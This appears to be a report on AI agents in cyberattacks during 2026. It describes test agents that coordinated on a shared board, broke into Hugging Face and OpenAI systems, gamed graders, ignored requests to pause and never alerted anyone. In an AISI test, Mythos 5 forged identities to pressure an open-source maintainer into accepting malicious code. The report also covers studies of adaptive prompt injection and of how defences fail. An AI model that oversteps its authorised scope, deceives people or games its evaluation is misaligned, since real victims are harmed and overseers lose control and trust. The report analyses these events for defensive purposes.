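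OpenAI did not recognise its own agents either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, shortly after noon UTC, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory. Over the next few hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Responders began stopping the tests more than five hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and this overlap connected the two investigations. OpenAI publicly confirmed its role on 21 July.

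This intrusion was unattended by the standard applied to other attacks, because the agents chose the targets and approved each escalation themselves, as GTG-1002's operators had done in their attack. The agents also had resources that few attackers could match. Many of the records that Wijk and colleagues studied run to millions of tokens each, so the agents on the board probably used billions of tokens in total.

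### How the agents divided the work

Each agent could use only a limited amount of computing on its task. About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer with the same task and a much higher limit messaged the agent that had started the board. That agent passed on its notes, and the newcomer became the board's most active organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often handed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that began with the newcomer.

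The board had no single leader, however. Even when it was active, the newcomer sent only about a tenth of all assignments, and it played a minor part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers became one of the main coordinators there. Other agents specialised in finding credentials, testing exploits or passing on messages.

The agents also ran experiments whose results would have been useless to a lone agent. An agent normally stops running when it submits its answer, so it never learns how the test checks that answer. Through the board, it could arrange for other agents to receive information after it had stopped. Some of these experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task, so organisers recruited agents that had little compute left or no longer expected to pass, and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises.

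To avoid interfering with one another, agents adopted rules such as announcing a plan and waiting for objections. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Another group ignored requests to pause and kept blocking a queue that other agents were using. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began to publish cryptographic keys, which let others check who had signed a message. Even so, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

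Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. They caught the model making mistakes and accepting agents' own descriptions of events too readily, and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the accounts of why particular agents did what they did.

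### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four causes. The first is that training had rewarded cheating. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a shortcut scores as well as a real solution, training reinforces the shortcut. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and got a high score. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal research model.

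The second cause is persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

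The number of impossible tasks may be higher. The designers' estimate of 30–40% would mean roughly 270 to 360 tasks. OpenAI's version of the test accepted any correct answer, including one an agent got by cheating, so some tasks that OpenAI counts as solved may have had no legitimate solution.

Unauthorised communication is the third cause. OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through a tool it provides, and believes that they carried this habit over to situations without the tool. In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

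The fourth cause is that agents adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent paused after writing in its reasoning that this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but here no attacker wrote the message.

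Agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, so it should continue. A few refused to take part, and at least one avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that considered alerting a person and found only three to six, none of which alerted anyone. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others wrote that they had no way to do it.

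OpenAI has good evidence that these four behaviours were present, but less evidence of how much each contributed. It reports no experiment that removed one cause at a time. Without the impossible tasks, for example, agents might never have needed the board, or they might still have used it to finish possible tasks faster. OpenAI also admits that it could have responded earlier to the warning signs and had not applied its strongest safeguards to these tests.

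### What the agents were looking for

In its first public account, OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had searched it mainly for clues about how the test would check their method. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer for any of their tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which says that a success counts only if the agent exploits the assigned flaw, so they expected to fail if they submitted an answer obtained in another way.

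OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scoring system and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. Many agents had both motives, since 97 showed some interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The classifications are good evidence that interest in the scoring system was widespread, but weaker evidence that it was the main motive.

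OpenAI's August account comes closer to this view. It still describes looking up solutions as a main motive, but adds that many agents kept attacking because of what they believed about the scoring. The agents' motive affects what might have prevented the attack. If they wanted only the answers, keeping those answers off Hugging Face would have removed their reason to break in. If they wanted to learn about the scoring, telling them how the test worked or letting them report that a task was impossible would have helped more.

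The investigators were not completely independent. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models and could remove confidential information from their report. However, they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They also disagreed with the company's first account of the motive, which suggests that they did not simply adopt its view.

### A real software project in a UK test

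On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute discovered that agents in its tests had attacked outsiders. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run.

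In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. The agent also sent people files and messages intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only a person's caution had prevented it.

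Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for Sol. These runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. Most of the actions came from one sustained series of events, so 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself.

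AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not need to escape to reach their victims. It had not told them to avoid attacking or deceiving outsiders, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete inside the range. This error cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, because they also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

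When AISI published the report, it had mixed evidence and could not yet tell when Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed that its targets were fictional. An agent that knowingly deceives real people to finish a task has a more serious fault than one that mistakes them for part of a test and needs clearer information. AISI also warned that it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

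### Claude's attacks on real systems

Some of Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests, the company disclosed in late July. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

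Anthropic eventually counted four such incidents. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software collection. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. Anthropic searched its records and found no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic's agents had more reason than OpenAI's to think their targets were part of the test, because their instructions said so.

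The search first flagged 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it would have caught others like them. But it relied on Claude to judge what Claude models had done, much as Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on a separate review of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that used the company's sandbox software, the review found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. It found that models had taken advantage of faulty settings in some sandboxes, but without compromising anything outside them. Anthropic has also added a program that monitors for agents that try to escape a test or unexpectedly gain internet access. The program blocks the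 action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What this means for deployed products

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests and were not in use by OpenAI's customers. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The tests also left out the instructions that OpenAI gives its products, and no second model reviewed risky actions.

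OpenAI later measured the effect of some of these protections. On ExploitGym tasks, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they used the software and instructions from OpenAI's products. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs where OpenAI tried it. These results suggest that customers are much less likely than OpenAI's testers to see such an attack.

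The experiments do not show how often an attack would happen, because OpenAI has not published the starting rate. If 5% of test runs had led to an attack, a hundredfold drop would leave five attacks in 10,000 runs. Most customers do not give agents impossible hacking tasks, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI designed them after the incident to measure the behaviour it had just seen. A developer who gives an agent different instructions may get less protection.

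AISI says the models it tested are not commercially available in the same configuration, but this difference is smaller for Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Those customers may well give the model difficult security tasks like AISI's. How much they can rely on AISI's reassurance depends largely on whether they also give the model open internet access.

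Cyber filters may also miss harmful actions that do not look like hacking, such as creating a fake identity to pressure someone. The attack on Hugging Face, the attacks in AISI's test and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during evaluations, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary use. Replit's agent, a product, had earlier ignored its user's instructions, but it damaged only a database that it could already change. No deployed product launched a large intrusion unprompted in any of these cases.

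## How common AI-run attacks are

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of cyberattacks that AI agents run. Such attacks were probably rare until the summer of 2026 and have become much more common since about September, but the evidence is patchy. An AI company can read what attackers ask its own models to do. Security firms study victims' records and attackers' unsecured servers, and government agencies rely largely on victims' reports.

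### Accounts that Anthropic banned

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts. They summarised what each account had done with Claude in the year to March 2026 and matched the activity to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave them 13,873 observations. This method can find attackers before they reach a victim, which an investigation of a breach cannot do.

Most accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 84% used it to find ways to evade defences. Few used it for lateral movement. Use shifted slightly in the second half of the year, when observations of automated data theft rose by 6% and searches for accounts on breached systems rose by 9%, while tool development fell by 12%.

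The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the attacker poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. An account can score highly without a known victim, so successful attacks may not have increased at the same rate.

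Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could explain all of the rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting risky accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large change in six months, so attackers probably started to use Claude in more dangerous ways.

Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably overrepresents people who worked with Claude at length. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, a coding agent, but this figure does not measure how often the agent ran unattended.

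The sample also misses attackers who use other models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the low cost of recent attacks largely to widely available attack frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of model access. If bans push attackers towards open models, Anthropic could find fewer attackers even as attacks increase.

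### Attackers' servers and victims' records

TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), one attacker was using CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration testing tool. The tool divided the work among 44 agents, from reconnaissance to data theft and a written report. Over a short period in October 2026, the attacker used it to check for exploitable weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI calls this "validation activity", so the attacker may not have breached all of them.

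On another server, TrendAI found a campaign led by a person who used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. In one intrusion, the attacker stole land records, email data and Windows credentials from a mapping server that still had its default login. The third server belonged to an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to develop tools and scripts. A count of AI attacks could include all three cases, but agents ran the attack in only one.

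An attacker's server is good evidence because it can hold the tools, target lists and command histories. However, investigators can only find servers that attackers fail to protect. Google found exploit_agent this way, and Unit 42 could read the Zhuhai hacker's files because the hacker's own agent had exposed them. Careful attackers are therefore probably underrepresented in this evidence. If agents often expose files by mistake, attackers who use them will also be easier to find than those who work by hand.

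Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published in November, covers attacks that used the Cairn framework. Although the title refers to autonomous AI, people ran the operations, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). The attackers carried out 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or retrieved data at 10. The researchers could not link every operation to a target, so these numbers do not give a success rate.

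*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes agents that carried out intrusions with standard tools. Unit 42 tracked more than 10 such campaigns between July and September, against targets in government, manufacturing, education and other sectors, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). In every case, the attacker got in through a vulnerable web application and planted a webshell before handing the work to an agent.

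One of these agents ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or one every 10.5 seconds on average. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands when a person was in control. Another campaign used more than 8,000 commands in 12 days. At the human pace, that would take about 53 hours of continuous work, which one person could fit into 12 days. The agents' speed therefore saved a lot of labour, but people could have done the same work.

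### How investigators recognise an agent

Investigators who have only a victim's records usually have to infer that an agent was involved. Unit 42 found section headings and notes of the model's reasoning in the attackers' scripts. Such text is good evidence that a model wrote a script, but a person could have asked a chatbot for it and run it by hand.

Unit 42 found other signs of AI use in a ransom case covered by eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*. Several agents appeared to be working in parallel, and structured files carried information between sessions. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker also claimed to have used leading AI models and specialised attack frameworks. The files are better evidence than this claim, because an extortionist has a reason to exaggerate.

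The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as common signs of an agent. (The FBI now writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order.) Ordinary malware and scanners can also reuse credentials and send requests quickly, so a sensible change to a request after an unfamiliar error is better evidence of a language model. Investigators who rely mainly on speed may mistake ordinary automation for AI.

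A trace is also weaker evidence of an agent when agents are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trace appears in 90% of attacks run by agents and 5% of attacks run by ordinary scripts. If agents run one attack in 100, only about 15% of the attacks with that trace involve an agent. If agents run one in five, about 82% do. Investigators therefore need some idea of how common agents are before they can use traces to count them.

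Some tools can be recognized by name, but a count of attacks based on those names would miss any attacker who changed them. The FBI found that the name of ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing framework, may appear in file names and in the text that the software sends to identify itself to websites. Attackers can change that text, and the FBI has seen friendly words such as "authorized" in it.

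Companies that sell defences have a reason to emphasise the threat. At an August briefing reported by CyberScoop, Unit 42's Rubin said organisations were poorly prepared for attacks at machine speed, and the company warned that AI had given attackers the advantage. Yet Piazza, also speaking for Unit 42, told IT Brew in the summer that AI attacks were still rare. That remark is more persuasive because it did not help sell the company's products, but it came before the rise that governments reported in the autumn.

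### Five confirmed attacks in Switzerland

Switzerland has published one of the few official counts. The country's cyber agency, the NCSC, announced its first confirmed cases in an advisory of 24 November 2026, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, and stated that the attackers had breached the victim in every one. According to Constantin's *Swiss cyber chief* (2026), the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave a count of five attacks two days later, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecoms suppliers, and two of those succeeded. None caused a major outage.

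The agency has not explained why its director counted a failed attack when the advisory listed none. It may have learned of one in the meantime. Four out of five is a poor estimate of how often agents succeed, because a company that blocks an attack may not investigate or even notice it. The smaller companies among the victims reported voluntarily, so others may have been attacked without reporting it.

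Five is also a small number compared with the agency's normal workload. The Swiss NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026) records 27,128 voluntary reports in the first half of 2026, about 150 a day, though these include scams and phishing. A better comparison is the 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure in the same period, about eight a week. Three attacks by agents within days would be a substantial share of a week's mandatory reports.

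The Swiss agency also found that the number of attack agents available online had almost doubled since October. That figure counts tools rather than attacks or victims, as The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) points out. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed online between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the code disappeared from GitHub on 8 October, so its removal did not stop people from using it. But some of the panels belong to researchers and to teams that test their own organisations' defences, so this count does not measure attacks either.

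### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Japan's figures are much larger but weaker evidence about AI. They come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), which summarises businesses' reports of unauthorised access to personal data.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting more than 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 |
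| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 45 |

Businesses made about two-thirds as many reports in 16 days as in the whole previous fiscal year, when there were 1,256, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

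The regulator's table does not separate attacks that used AI from others. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by Nippon.com's staff, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. There is direct evidence, including TrendAI's findings about CyberStrikeAI, that some attackers used such tools against Japan in October. But even if the attacker had breached all 16 Japanese organisations that TrendAI identified, and each had reported it, those reports would make up only about 2% of the 830.

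These figures could exaggerate the rise. Businesses must report possible leaks as well as confirmed ones, and the table counts each leak in the month when the regulator received the first report, so an October report may concern an earlier attack. On 7 October, the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, also published an alert about large leaks, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026), which may have led more companies to check their systems.

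One break-in can also produce many reports, because both a contractor and its clients may report it. If a payroll company with 50 clients loses their data, the regulator could receive 51 reports. Such duplicate reporting may have mattered more during the autumn. In December, Nippon.com reported a surge in breaches through outside contractors in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).

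For these effects to explain the whole increase, each break-in would have to produce about five times as many reports as in September. Reports of large leaks also rose about fivefold per day, and companies are less likely to overlook those even when nobody is paying attention. Break-ins probably did surge, although double reporting may make the surge look larger than it was. These figures are not enough to determine how much AI contributed, since a newly discovered flaw in a popular program could also cause a surge.

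### Warnings from Britain, Italy, India and the United States

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It gave no figure for the rise, which could have been from five cases to 20 or from 100 to 400. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors had described incidents involving attack frameworks, most often ARTEX. The NCSC considers current frameworks noisy and easy to detect, so its count should be more complete, but it warns that future ones may be stealthier.

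Italy's national response team has observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours. According to The Hacker News, the team found that each action looks like normal traffic on its own, so defenders have to consider the frequency, source and order of requests. This is compatible with the British view, because thousands of ordinary-looking requests can still be conspicuous together. But a small company that never examines its traffic as a whole could miss an attack and therefore not report it.

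India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has described more serious consequences in a warning. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that attackers changed business records or approval settings, then used the normal payment process to send money. The victims included financial companies and firms that support government-linked payments. CERT-In did not give the amounts or name the attackers in the warning. Another Indian agency put the losses from attacks on financial firms at tens of millions of rupees or more.

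A person with stolen credentials could also change a payee's details, so the payments alone are weak evidence of an agent. CERT-In's strongest evidence is the speed of a campaign against Indian financial organisations, in which it found that agents had cut the time from first entry to final damage from days to a few hours. It also found attack frameworks in use across business, government and universities.

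CERT-In also reported that AI agents under research and evaluation had gained unauthorised access to Indian systems. These cases resemble OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, so a count of intrusions run by agents may include some that were not criminal attacks.

On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted organisations worldwide, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI considers ARTEX one example of a wider move to "largely automated cyberattacks". Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau did not identify the targeted agencies or the attackers. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency's description can be used to calculate a rate. According to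 ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the tools.

The agencies that issued warnings broadly agree that attacks increased in the autumn, so the increase is unlikely to be just the result of one agency changing how it labels incidents. But their warnings are not fully independent. Authorities in Britain, Italy, India and the United States all mention ARTEX, so some may have seen the same attackers, and a warning in one country can prompt investigators elsewhere to look for the same tool. Agencies also use different terms, and an attack labeled "AI-assisted" in Britain may involve less autonomy than one attributed to an agent in Switzerland. Adding up national figures would therefore be misleading even if every country published one.

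### A new kind of threat or faster versions of old attacks

The Swiss NCSC regards its five cases as "a shift in the cyber threat landscape". In December, Britain's NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, arguing that progress in leading models changes the risks for every organisation. On this view, agents save attackers time and also let one person attack many organisations in parallel and finish before defenders can respond.

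Other findings suggest that attackers are doing the same things as before, but faster and more cheaply. Martin reports that in November Britain's NCSC saw no new weaknesses exploited in the attacks and thought the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. TrendAI concluded that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", though attackers can now try thousands at once. Schütz stressed that an agent cannot get into a system that has no flaw. Even in the 10-hour ransom case, which involved more than 50 techniques, Unit 42 found the methods mostly familiar.

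The evidence from real attacks better supports this second view. The British agency's two posts may not conflict, because the December title refers to what AI can do, while the November post describes attacks that had already happened. The most capable models have found zero-days in tests, but most documented attackers still use weak passwords, exposed keys and known flaws.

However, an old attack can have a different result when it happens faster. Suppose a company's security staff review alerts every morning. They have two or three chances to stop an intruder who needs three days to reach the payment system, but may have none if an agent gets there in three hours. Low cost also makes neglected weaknesses easier to exploit. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an agent in minutes.

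The NCSC believes that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is plausible because the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, but it assumes that organisations apply the practice consistently and quickly. The Swiss agency now advises them to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. An organisation that takes a week may have been reasonably secure when attackers were slower but may be exposed now.

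The British judgement also covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Agencies are most likely to notice noisy agents that look for easy targets, and the victims of those agents are the organisations most likely to have neglected basic precautions. An attack by a quiet agent that used a zero-day against a well-defended company would be harder to prevent and less likely to appear in the evidence.

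## Containing attacks and compromised agents

Most defences that work against AI agents predate them. An intruder still has to get in, move through the network and reach something valuable, and the network's owner can interrupt the attack at each of these points. An organisation that runs its own agents also has to limit the damage an agent can do if an attacker takes it over or it makes a mistake.

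### Faster updates and the cost of haste

Fixing a software flaw stops attacks that depend on it, but an agent can look for another way in. The worm built by Guan and colleagues also exploited weak passwords and bad settings, which software updates do not usually correct.

Updates are especially urgent for internet-facing equipment. Greig reports that 14% of the flaws attackers exploited between January and August 2026 affected security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network.

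Hurried updates can also cause damage. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email and office services, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

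The NSA's outage has the clearest connection to AI. The agency said an internal network went offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed October's alert about PHP flaws that AI had helped to find. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" as expected. Both accounts can be true, since an agency can install an urgent fix during scheduled maintenance.

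*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks drew a similar connection. But JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug, and Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, so haste explains at most some of the outages. Clayton expects more outages as companies and agencies modernise ageing systems, according to *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (Slashdot, 2026).

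An owner can compare the expected cost of rushing an update with that of testing it first. Suppose rushing adds a 1% chance of an outage costing $200,000, an expected cost of $2,000. If a week of testing adds a 0.5% chance of a breach costing $1 million, the expected cost of waiting is $5,000 and the owner should not wait. If attackers cannot reach the machine from the internet and the added chance of a breach is only 0.05%, the expected cost of waiting is $500 and the owner should test first. This supports the Swiss agency's decision to limit its 24-hour advice to critical updates on internet-facing systems.

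### Dividing the network

Dividing a network makes lateral movement harder. If a company splits 200 machines into ten equal groups that cannot connect to one another, an intruder on one machine can reach 19 others instead of 199. This also lowers a worm's R, the average number of machines that each infected machine infects. A stricter approach, zero trust, checks every request, even those from inside the network. Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of both but did not measure their effect, because every machine in their test network could reach every other.

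Real groups are rarely this separate because they often share login, email and backup systems. An AI agent with access to several groups also reconnects them, as Binance's internal AI tool may have done.

### Short-lived credentials

A thief has less time to use a credential that expires quickly. One criminal copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens in about 34 hours. If the thefts had come at a steady pace and each set had expired an hour after it was stolen, only about 60 would still have worked at the end.

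This helps less against agents that use each credential as soon as they find it. It may not help at all if the intruder can renew the credential, as GTG-20006 did with scheduled jobs. The owner then has to cancel the access that the renewals depend on and remove the intruder from the system.

### Detecting an agent by its pace

Agents work quickly and try many things, which makes them noticeable. An alarm that triggers at 200 commands an hour would take 35 minutes to detect the agent that Dekel and Fakterman timed at one command every 10.5 seconds.

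An attacker who knows about the alarm can slow the agent down. At the pace measured for people, about 150 commands an hour, the agent would stay under the limit, but its 800 commands would take more than five hours instead of 140 minutes. The alarm would still give defenders three more hours to notice other signs of the attack.

An alarm helps little unless someone acts on it in time, which in one network in the PaperCut campaign meant within minutes. Only an automatic response, such as disconnecting the machine, is that fast, but then each false alarm interrupts someone's work.

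### Prompt injection defences against attackers who adapt

Developers can mark outside text, train models to ignore commands in it, and filter out suspicious passages. Many of these defences work well against a fixed list of attacks but poorly against an attacker who adapts to them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, some against prompt injection and some against users trying to get a model to break its own rules. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that help the model distinguish the user's request from outside text let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so these figures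 are close to a worst case.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker far less to work with. The attacker, a language model, had six rounds to improve each injection and received only each version's success rate. These are the success rates against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
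| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adapted attack succeeded 52.4% of the time when the agent had no defence, so even the filters helped. But with PIGuard or ProtectAI, the agent completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because they removed text that it needed.

The filters did worst when the user let outside text decide what the agent should do. If the user asks the agent to complete everything on an online to-do list, for example, a malicious item can look like any other. PIGuard let through 54.2% of adapted attacks on such tasks, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the whole task.

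Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection without a filter. At Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 simulated tasks. An attack succeeded if the target took a particular action that the user had not requested, even once. Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attempt in 66% of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10%. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did so in 1%.

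This is a demanding test. If every attempt against Argon had been equally likely to work, a 34% loss rate would mean about one attempt in 770 succeeded. But the attackers seem to have learned as they went, winning 13 tasks in their first 150 attempts and 21 more in the remaining 170. A criminal who sent the same stranger 320 emails would arouse suspicion, but could practise on another copy of the model.

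The result also depended on which model ran the attack. Argon itself ran the strongest attack. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran it instead, Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in nearly every task. A model that resists today's attackers may therefore do worse against next year's. But Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, so Gemini products should be safer than the model was in these tests.

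### Fewer permissions

Some injections will get through, so owners also have to limit what an agent can do when it obeys one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires and withdrawing them afterwards. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and its partner agencies published guidance that advises against ever giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

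The architecture firm's office assistant, described earlier, could use the manager's mailbox, the shared drive, the website's code and the payment system. Suppose the manager can also reset the passwords of 15 other accounts by email. An attacker who controls the assistant can then reach 20 systems: the four it uses, the 15 accounts, and the client portal on the website's server.

The firm now removes the assistant's access to the website's code and the manager's mailbox. Staff instead forward what the assistant needs to its own email address. The attacker can then reach only two of the 20 systems, the shared drive and the payment system. The bookkeeper's check on new bank details also works again, because the question goes to a mailbox that the assistant cannot read.

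The assistant can still pay bills of up to £2,000. It can also still get into the client portal if someone has saved the website's password on the shared drive, so the firm has to remove such passwords too. The assistant can no longer sort the manager's inbox, which may have been the main reason for having it.

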